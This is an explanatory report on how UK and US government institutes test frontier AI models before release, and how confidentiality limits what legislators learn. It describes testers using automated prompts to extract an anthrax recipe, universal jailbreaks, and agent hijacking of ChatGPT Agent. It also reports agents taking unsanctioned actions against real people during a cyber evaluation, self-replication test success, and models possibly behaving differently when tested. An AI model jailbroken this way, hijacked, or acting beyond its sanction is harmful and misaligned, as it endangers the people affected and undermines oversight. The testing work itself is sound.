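# Confidentiality and what government AI model testing reveals to lawmakers

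## How governments test AI models before release, and who could see the results

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model, before its release, by someone outside the company that built it. The UK government's AI Security Institute and a much smaller center in the US Commerce Department both do this work. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies take part voluntarily, under agreements that keep much of what the testers learn confidential. Legislators in London and Washington are deciding whether and how to regulate the same models, but the officials who hold some of the best evidence about them may not be free to share it.

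### How a test works

The developer first gives the testers access to a model that the public cannot use yet, sometimes in a version with its refusals and filters switched off. The testers then assess two fairly separate things. The first is capability, meaning how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network if it did whatever the user asked. The second is the strength of the safeguards that stop a released model from giving that help. A very capable model with strong safeguards calls for a different response than a weak model with none, so a single safety score would leave out most of what a policymaker needs to know.

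The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives examples of both. To measure hacking capability, the UK institute gave models a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which usually takes a skilled person 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much faster. To measure safeguards, four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Testers can use these methods before or after a release, but testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix weaknesses before the public can exploit them.

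The findings then go back to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the attacking team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problem and report back. Findings also reach the government, since the institute works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats. The testers do not learn how the companies train and build the leading models, so they mostly have to judge a model by its behavior. In one research project, they are studying whether models notice that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make reassuring results less reliable.

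### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. Ministers set out its purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a command paper (a document the government formally presents to Parliament) from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department argued that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify them, and that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Governments therefore had a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems".

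Public accountability calls for openness, but governments have their own testers partly because those testers can work with secrets. The department said the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. That promise is flexible and does not name legislators, so they would have to count as policymakers or wait until the findings were shared with the public.

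The paper was much firmer about the institute's limits. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or "hold responsibility for any release decisions", and its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. As of 2026, it still has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. Any influence it has comes from sharing its findings, so who receives them matters more than it would for an agency that could block a release.

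Ministers have since narrowed the institute's subject and moved it closer to the prime minister. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the responsible minister, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said it would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The original plan had included bias and other effects on society. Published findings about weapons are more likely to help an attacker than findings about bias, so officials could now have good reason to withhold a larger share of the institute's work. Kyle also promised to keep both Houses of Parliament updated.

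In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Two months later Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The taskforce sits in the prime minister's own office, so testers now have a very short route to ministers. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. It still publishes research, but it keeps a lot private and shares that only with certain agencies and companies.

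The institute had about 100 employees in May 2026. DSIT (2025) planned a budget of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### The US center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI and to offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

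In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The center was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

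The center is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. A developer can decline to sign, and the center has no power of its own to block a release.

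The center is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its research.

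Who hears from the center first has also become less clear. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the center reports directly to the NIST director. But in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

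### Four audiences and seven pieces of evidence

The developer, ministers and officials, legislators, and the public might each learn something from a test. (In the United States, the president's cabinet and advisers fill the role that ministers do in Britain.) The developer usually learns the most about its own model. Ministers and officials get reports and briefings from people who work for them. The public gets publications and press reports, and legislators get those plus whatever the executive tells them.

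It is tempting to ask simply whether each group saw "the results", but a test produces several facts, and any of them can go missing separately:

- that a test took place
- which model the testers examined
- the method
- the result
- the threshold for concern, meaning the level at which the testers or the developer would start to worry
- the developer's response
- the date

The New York Times' two examples of broken safeguards were uneven in what they disclosed. In the anthrax case, readers learned that a test took place, roughly how it worked and how it ended, but not which model failed, because the newspaper agreed to withhold the name for safety reasons. In the ChatGPT case, they learned the product and that the attack took six hours, but almost nothing about the method or what OpenAI changed afterwards. Neither account included a threshold, so a legislator can't tell whether six hours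 is alarming or an improvement on last year's models. A legislator would also need to know when testers found a weakness, because a company has time to act on one found two months before launch but not on one found the day before.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Officials and companies withhold these facts on three main grounds, which people often run together.

Commercial confidentiality protects a developer's trade secrets, release plans and other business information. There is a strong argument for it when testing is voluntary, since a company that expects its launch date to leak can decline to submit its next model. Security confidentiality means withholding information that could help an attacker or harm national security, such as a working method for extracting weapons instructions. Formal classification is narrower. It applies when a government marks information as secret, which restricts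 it to people with clearance and a need to know. Much security-sensitive material is never classified. The US center describes its evaluations as unclassified, so unless someone classifies the findings later, withholding them requires a different justification.

Suppose a company called Fennel plans to launch a model, Fennel 3, on May 1 and gives a government institute access in March. The table shows what each of the first two grounds would probably remove.

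| Piece of evidence | In the invented case | Commercial ground | Security ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The institute tested a Fennel model | Withheld until launch | Open |
| Which model | Fennel 3 | Withheld until launch | Withheld until Fennel fixes the weakness |
| Method | 40 tasks in planning laboratory work, and a trick that beats the filter | Open | Withheld |
| Result | 31 tasks solved; filter beaten in 5 hours | Open if nobody can trace it to Fennel | Open in outline |
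| Threshold for concern | 25 tasks | Open | Open, unless it shows what an attacker needs |
| Developer's response | A second filter, which took 30 hours to beat | Filter design withheld | Filter design withheld |
| Date | March 2 to 20 | Withheld until launch | Open |

If only the commercial ground applies, the institute can still announce in April that an unnamed model exceeded its threshold for concern on laboratory planning. If only the security ground applies, and Fennel has dealt with the weakness, the institute can name the model and say that it found a serious problem, without saying how. Either statement would be somewhat useful to a legislator. If both grounds apply before launch, the institute can disclose little more than the threshold and perhaps a result too vague to act on.

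Classification works differently because it limits who may read information as well as what may be disclosed. If officials classify the whole report on Fennel 3, a cleared minister may read all seven pieces, but a legislator without clearance may read none, even after the launch on May 1. The legislator can read the report only after an official declassifies it or the legislator gains the right to see it.

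### How legislators find out what the executive knows

Both testing bodies belong to the executive, the branch that runs the government day to day, and their staff answer to ministers or to the president's appointees. A minister can therefore receive a warning about a problem without asking for it. Legislators are outside that chain and generally have to ask. British members of Parliament put questions to ministers, and their select committees call witnesses and request papers. Committees of the US Congress hold hearings, write to agencies, issue subpoenas and can write reporting duties into law. These powers work best when a legislator already knows roughly what to ask for, but a legislator may not know that there was a test.

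In 2026, Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, relied on a Financial Times story when he asked Burnham in the Commons about a model that Anthropic had reportedly withheld from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even a committee chair could not count on prompt access to the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, asked in July to meet it and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament.

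The institute's letter to Burnham became public much faster. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent him the four-page letter, dated November 29, and the next day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons committees. He had the institute publish it that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Legislators and the public thus got a serious warning within about a day because the prime minister chose to release it.

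In principle, freedom of information law lets anyone request records from a public body without relying on a minister's goodwill. Officials must release the records unless a listed exemption applies. Britain's act has exemptions for commercial interests and national security, but officials must normally weigh the public interest in disclosure before applying either one. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt without this weighing. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then go to a tribunal.

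The American act, known as FOIA, exempts properly classified records, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and some internal deliberations. It has no general public-interest test like the British one. A requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, and the court may require the agency to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. Even with every result blacked out, the index can show that a document exists, who wrote it and when. In both countries, officials may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a record, in which case the requester does not even learn whether a test took place.

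FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch interprets "Congress" here to mean the body as a whole, usually acting through its committees and their chairs. On that reading, a member who files a request alone has the same rights under the act as any other requester.

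## What the testing agreements say about confidentiality

The promises officials make to a developer before a test partly determine what they can tell a legislator about it. Those promises belong in a testing agreement, under which the developer gives a government body early access to a model. Britain has published several memoranda with developers, but they contain no terms for reporting test findings. The US government has announced its agreements without publishing their texts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer may block a report. They have to rely on official statements, a federal statute and how past findings became public.

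### The Bletchley understanding

The earliest document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is public. It is the chair's statement from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft discussed testing the next generation of models. Participants agreed that these models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. The statement records plans and ambitions rather than legal obligations, and no company promised access to any particular model.

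Governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". That condition lets each government decide what to withhold. The participants said they wanted to support public trust, but none committed to publishing results or informing a legislature.

They also gave each government a role in arranging outside tests of models developed in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the understanding gave the UK institute no right to test their models. At most, Britain could expect to hear the results of tests run by others, and the institute needed the companies' consent to run its own.

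### The American memoranda of 2024

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the center would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. NIST did not explain what made a model major, or who would decide. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

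NIST said the center planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not mention publishing results or briefing Congress, so the UK institute had a clearer role in the arrangement than American legislators did.

### Three published British memoranda

Britain has been more open about its agreements. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) appeared in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) in December. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and they cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services.

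| Developer | Access to models | Sharing of information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No terms; the company and the institute continue joint research on capabilities and security risks | No terms for test findings |
| OpenAI | No terms | Possibly a new technical information-sharing programme with the institute, and work to deepen knowledge of models "across government" |
| Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for the institute, under a memorandum lasting 36 months | Technical exchange with the institute on capabilities, signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and security risks |

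Of the three agreements, OpenAI's memorandum comes closest to having a term on passing knowledge to other departments, but only as something the partnership "may include". None of the three has a clause on publishing test results, informing Parliament or letting a company review a draft.

The actual confidentiality terms are probably in separate agreements. Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which means that it leaves any such agreement intact, and the one with Google DeepMind refers to "existing or future" ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it changed its name in February 2025, reports that the institute had already carried out several pre-deployment tests. The oldest of the three memoranda, Anthropic's, dates from that same month, so those tests must have run on some earlier understanding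 with the companies. One can infer that this took the form of binding confidentiality agreements, because it would be odd for a company to hand over an unreleased model without one.

A binding agreement would also matter to anyone requesting information under Britain's freedom of information law. The act exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. That exemption could cover a company's documents about its model, but it applies less clearly to a score that the institute's own staff produced.

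Google DeepMind and the institute have a separate research memorandum that provides for publication. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the AI Security Institute promises shared data and ideas and joint publications, starting with work on AI's economic effects and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, called this work foundational security and safety research. The resulting papers are not reports on how Google's next model did in its tests.

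### The American agreements of May 2026

The US center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, like the 2024 memoranda. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST listed their purposes as including "information-sharing", voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities. NIST did not mention Congress or publication.

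By NIST's account, agencies could share findings quite widely within the executive branch. The provision for classified testing may make it harder to share them outside it. Testing in a classified environment doesn't automatically make the results classified, but a method or comparison that draws on secret intelligence could make the whole report classified.

NIST said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST also disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Congress could learn from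 this that testing was happening, but not which models were tested or how they performed.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreements with the US and UK governments. Microsoft said it would develop methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing with the US center. With the UK institute, it would study high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft promised to "share what we learn", without saying when or in how much detail. That commits Microsoft to share something but lets it choose what, and leaves open what either government may publish about the company.

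Members of Congress have had trouble finding out even this much. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about press reports that the center had removed documentation about its testing agreements and had been blocked from publishing assessments. He asked for the justification by September 1 (Khanna, 2026). The administration also has not published its separate review framework, dated July 31.

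### Whether research law protects the results

The legal form of the American agreements affects how much of a test result the center may withhold from a requester. Federal law has a special category, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for joint work between a government laboratory and an outside party. Under the U.S. Code, the government contributes staff, equipment or other resources but no money. The outside party contributes its own resources, which can include money, and the work must be specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. A company that lends NIST an unreleased model for joint work on testing methods could plausibly meet that definition.

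If a testing agreement is a CRADA, the law treats what the company brings differently from what the research produces:

- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. This is a flat ban, with no expiry date.
- The laboratory's director may protect the results of the research for up to five years after they come into being, including from FOIA requests. This applies only to results that would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information if they had come from the company. The agency can extend the total to 30 years if the information could reasonably need that long to reach commercialization, as nuclear technology might.

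In the invented case of Fennel 3, the design of the company's filter would fall under the ban. The model's score of 31 tasks out of 40 would be a result, which the director could protect for five years if it was commercially sensitive enough, but could also release the day after launch. Protecting the score for 30 years would be hard to justify, because the model will be obsolete in two years.

The CRADA protection for test results fills a gap in FOIA. The usual exemption for confidential business information covers what an agency obtains from outside the government, and a score produced by government testers doesn't obviously qualify. Without a CRADA, the center would need a different exemption or would have to argue that releasing the score would reveal information the company had provided. The CRADA secrecy provisions don't mention Congress. An agency reluctant to brief a committee might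 cite the flat ban on disclosure, and the committee could reply that Congress never wrote the ban to apply to itself.

The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the testing agreements are not CRADAs. Officials called them memoranda of understanding in 2024 and again in May 2026. In between, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) used the term CRADA for an agreement with a nonprofit software developer. The difference in labels is probably deliberate. But the statutory definition covers "any agreement" with the required features, whatever its title. Each agency must keep a record of its CRADAs, so the Commerce Department could answer the question by checking its own record.

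The OpenMined project aims to reduce the drawbacks of some secrecy with software meant to let organizations run an evaluation together while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If this works well, a company could submit a model without exposing it, and testers could use sensitive questions without handing them over, though someone would still have to decide who sees the score.

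### Who can change a report before it appears

A developer that reads a draft might only be able to point out factual errors, which is useful to everyone because testers don't know how the company built the model. It might be able to request redactions, which the institute could accept or reject. Or it might have a veto, in which case the public would see only reports the company allowed. The public memoranda and announcements neither grant nor rule out any of these powers. Neither institute has publicly explained which of them developers have, and the developers' announcements don't settle it either.

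The UK institute has described its own process. Before it receives a model, it writes up its methods and a draft report, including the form the headline claims will take. Its research directors and outside advisers have time to criticize the plan at that stage, which makes it somewhat harder to soften the design of a test after seeing the result. The institute then aims to report its results to the developer before release, so the developer can dispute a finding privately. That is different from having a right to approve a public report.

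The institute also withholds some information from developers, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. It wants companies to guarantee they won't log its tests, and it wants to share enough for a company to trust and act on a result without revealing the full method. The institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might involve national security.

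Even without a formal veto, a developer has a lot of influence because it can withhold its next model, as Anthropic reportedly did in 2026. Hersey (2025) reports in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, said companies cooperate because they want problems pointed out. If Ilott is right, a private report gives developers everything they want, and they have little reason to accept stronger publication terms unless a government makes them or offers something in return.

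### Sharing between the two institutes

The US center already had an agreement with the UK institute when it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described a memorandum for joint work on research, guidance and a common approach to testing. The UK institute reported that the two had begun joint testing. A later memorandum between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, commits them to advance the partnership by improving their understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff.

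Under these arrangements, one government can share a finding with the other across the Atlantic before either legislature receives it. The public texts don't settle whether the developer must agree first. A company that gave a model to one government might well object to the other receiving the results, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the two institutes together. Britain is extending this kind of cooperation to other countries. Its memorandum with Australia covers information about emerging capabilities and risks, as well as good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

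In July 2026 the institutes released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Khanna quoted the assessment, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the testers would not have needed Moonshot's permission or a confidentiality agreement. That may be why they could name the model and describe its failure so soon.

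### One finding on its way out

The 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, shows where a finding can lose detail. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the US center found two new vulnerabilities in the product. Its testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI system then follows. This let them take remote control of a session and impersonate the user under certain conditions. The attack worked about half the time.

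From there, the route has at least seven points where someone could learn less than the testers did. Some are documented, and others are inferred from the terms above.

1. OpenAI decided what access to give (documented). The companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which allowed more sophisticated attacks. With thinner access, the center might have found nothing, and there would have been nothing to withhold.
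2. The testers limited who knew (documented for the UK institute, inferred for the US center). The UK institute works in named groups on a need-to-know basis, with one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment test. An official outside the group might see only the code names.
3. OpenAI heard about the flaws and deployed fixes within one business day (documented). That was clearly good for users. It also meant that anyone who heard later would hear about a solved problem, and could easily underrate how serious it had been.
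4. Officials shared the finding with other parts of government and with Britain (partly inferred). NIST said that the center completed this work in partnership with the UK institute. How much technical detail crossed over, and whether other US agencies received it, is not public.
5. Someone settled the public wording (inferred). OpenAI and the center would both have wanted to check that it gave nothing useful to attackers. Either could have asked for more cuts than security required.
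6. OpenAI published the finding (documented). NIST referred readers to the companies' own blog posts. Readers learned the product, the number of flaws, the success rate and the speed of the repair, which is a good deal more than many tests yield. They would still have struggled to judge whether a 50% success rate was alarming. The UK institute had said before its renaming that testers and companies still needed a shared standard for thresholds, so a missing threshold may simply not exist.
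7. Legislators read what everyone else read (inferred). The announced terms gave Congress no separate report, so a member who wanted the details that OpenAI left out would have had to know to ask.

Public disclosure of a similar finding would now depend even more on the company. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If OpenAI fixed the next flaw and chose not to disclose it, the public might learn of it only through a leak, a records request or a question from Congress.

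## What the UK institute publishes: anonymized, aggregated and named results

The UK institute still publishes test results, so a British legislator can learn a good deal about AI models without asking a minister. How much the legislator can learn depends on whether the institute anonymizes the results, aggregates them or names the models. In May 2024 it replaced the models' names with colors. In December 2025 it combined two years of tests into industry-wide trends, and in 2026 it has regularly named the models it tested.

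### Five models under color names

The AI Security Institute published its first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on May 20, 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. They covered five language models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Accounts that count four models are probably based on the safeguards results, which leave out Yellow. Only Purple, Green and Blue appear in the results for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

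The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to get past an obstacle to find a hidden piece of text. The institute used 83 public challenges aimed at high school students and 12 aimed at university students. It added 10 private ones, because a model's training data might have included the public challenges and their solutions. The best models solved more than half of the school-level challenges but struggled with the university-level ones. They did about as well on the private challenges, so they probably hadn't just memorized answers. On more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, most models performed about as well as human experts. As agents, Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour, and none of the longer ones.

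The safeguards results were more worrying. When the testers asked four of the models harmful questions directly, most models rarely complied, but Green complied with up to 28% of the questions in the institute's private set. The testers then tried simple attacks, some of which only involved pasting the question into a prepared prompt. When they made five attempts at each question, all four models complied at least once with almost every question.

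All five models were already in public use when the institute tested them in April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Hiding their names therefore did not protect a launch date. The security argument for hiding them was also fairly weak. Simple attacks worked on all four models in the safeguards test, so naming them would not have pointed attackers to an unusually vulnerable one, except perhaps Green.

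The institute gave no reason for the color names. One likely motive was to keep the goodwill of AI companies, since it depended on them to grant access voluntarily. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* recounts that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticized this limitation three days earlier. A company that saw a rival embarrassed in the institute's first results might have withheld its own next model.

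Each developer received detailed findings about its own model, but Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A member of Parliament could learn that a model from a major company complied with more than a quarter of one set of dangerous requests without any attempt to trick it, but not whether government departments were using that model.

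The color-coded results also left out some of the institute's most sensitive work, its testing of models before release. It had already tested one frontier model this way and promised to share more about such tests "in due course". In November and December 2024, the institute and the US center published joint reports on two named models.

### Two years of tests in one report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The testers normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. Many of the charts plot the best score any model had reached so far, by model release date. This shows what the most capable model could do at a given time, but it doesn't show how far behind the others were.

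The main numbers are striking:

- **Hacking.** In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By the third quarter of 2025 the best models completed 50% on average. In the second quarter of that year, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks typically need more than ten years of experience.
- **Length of hacking tasks.** The tasks that models could complete without help grew from under 10 minutes of an expert's time in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute put the doubling time at roughly eight months.
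- **Biology.** People without a scientific background used frontier models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible version were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet.
- **Evading control.** Success on tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously.

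(The summary of the report gives a different starting point for apprentice-level hacking, just over 10% in early 2024. That is a few months later than the 9% figure, so the two are compatible.)

The institute also found universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested. To show that safeguards were improving, it compared two leading systems released six months apart, which it called Model A and Model B. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on Model A. Breaking Model B's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the best defended areas, and the institute warned that progress in other areas had been much more limited.

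The institute wrote, "We do not label specific models or companies," explaining that it wanted to show broad trends and not compare developers. Leaving out the names was an editorial choice based on the report's purpose. The institute also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks, but for security reasons, to prevent misuse.

The institute did not anonymize everything. Just before it introduced Models A and B, it credited OpenAI and Anthropic by name with techniques that had made safeguards stronger. It also reported that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, but it did not name those systems. Legislators could therefore learn which companies had helped strengthen safeguards, but not whose systems were vulnerable. Anonymity was not a general rule at the time, either. According to its list of publications, the institute had published findings in November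 2025 about the behavior of three named Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

The report covers many systems, and the testing was not all done before release or all done after it. The testers had access to some models before the public did, and tested later versions of others. The newest apprentice-level figure is for the third quarter of 2025, so legislators could first read it at least two months after that quarter ended.

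### Named reports in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the AI Security Institute published its test results for the model later that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's chart also named several OpenAI models.

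The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower". A newer version later solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Because the model was named in both results, outsiders could see that the same family of models had gone from failing the simulation to sometimes solving it.

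Outsiders could also check the company's claims against public evidence, which nobody could have done for the Purple model. Some skeptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how dangerous the model was, and the research group Epoch AI responded with *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a compilation of all the public evidence it could find.

In summer 2026 the institute disclosed a failure in its own testing. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, reportedly 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published this while it was still responding to the incident. A follow-up on October 23 named Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was already released, and examined why it had behaved that way. The institute and Anthropic both had obvious reasons to keep quiet, so this is fairly good evidence that the institute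 can publish bad news promptly and name the model involved.

The most detailed case is the AI Security Institute's December 1 report on OpenAI's models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company's network with much stronger security than The Last Ones. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the institute had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier simulations but planted none in this one, and that experts reviewed the design for weaknesses. The test took five months to build, and the institute expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

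| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50, so the medians are a better guide to what a typical attempt would take. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

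The institute disclosed its test conditions, including its own setup error. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Even so, the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than this test measured.

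The testers examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its own safety documentation on November 17 and launched the model at about the same time. The institute's public report followed on December 1, about two weeks after launch. This schedule protected the launch date and made the results public while the model was new, but legislators who wanted to question the release beforehand had no institute report to rely on.

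On the day of the report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on defending their networks, published its own response. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models changed the risks for every organization. Publishing a result can therefore help defenders even if it leaves out how an attack works, because they may need to know that the attack has become cheap to carry out.

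### What a legislator can conclude

Suppose a legislator has only the apprentice-level hacking figure from the Trends Report and the December report on OpenAI's models. The table compares them with the seven facts that a test can produce.

| Piece of evidence | Apprentice-level figure | December report |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Yes, as part of tests on more than 30 systems | Yes |
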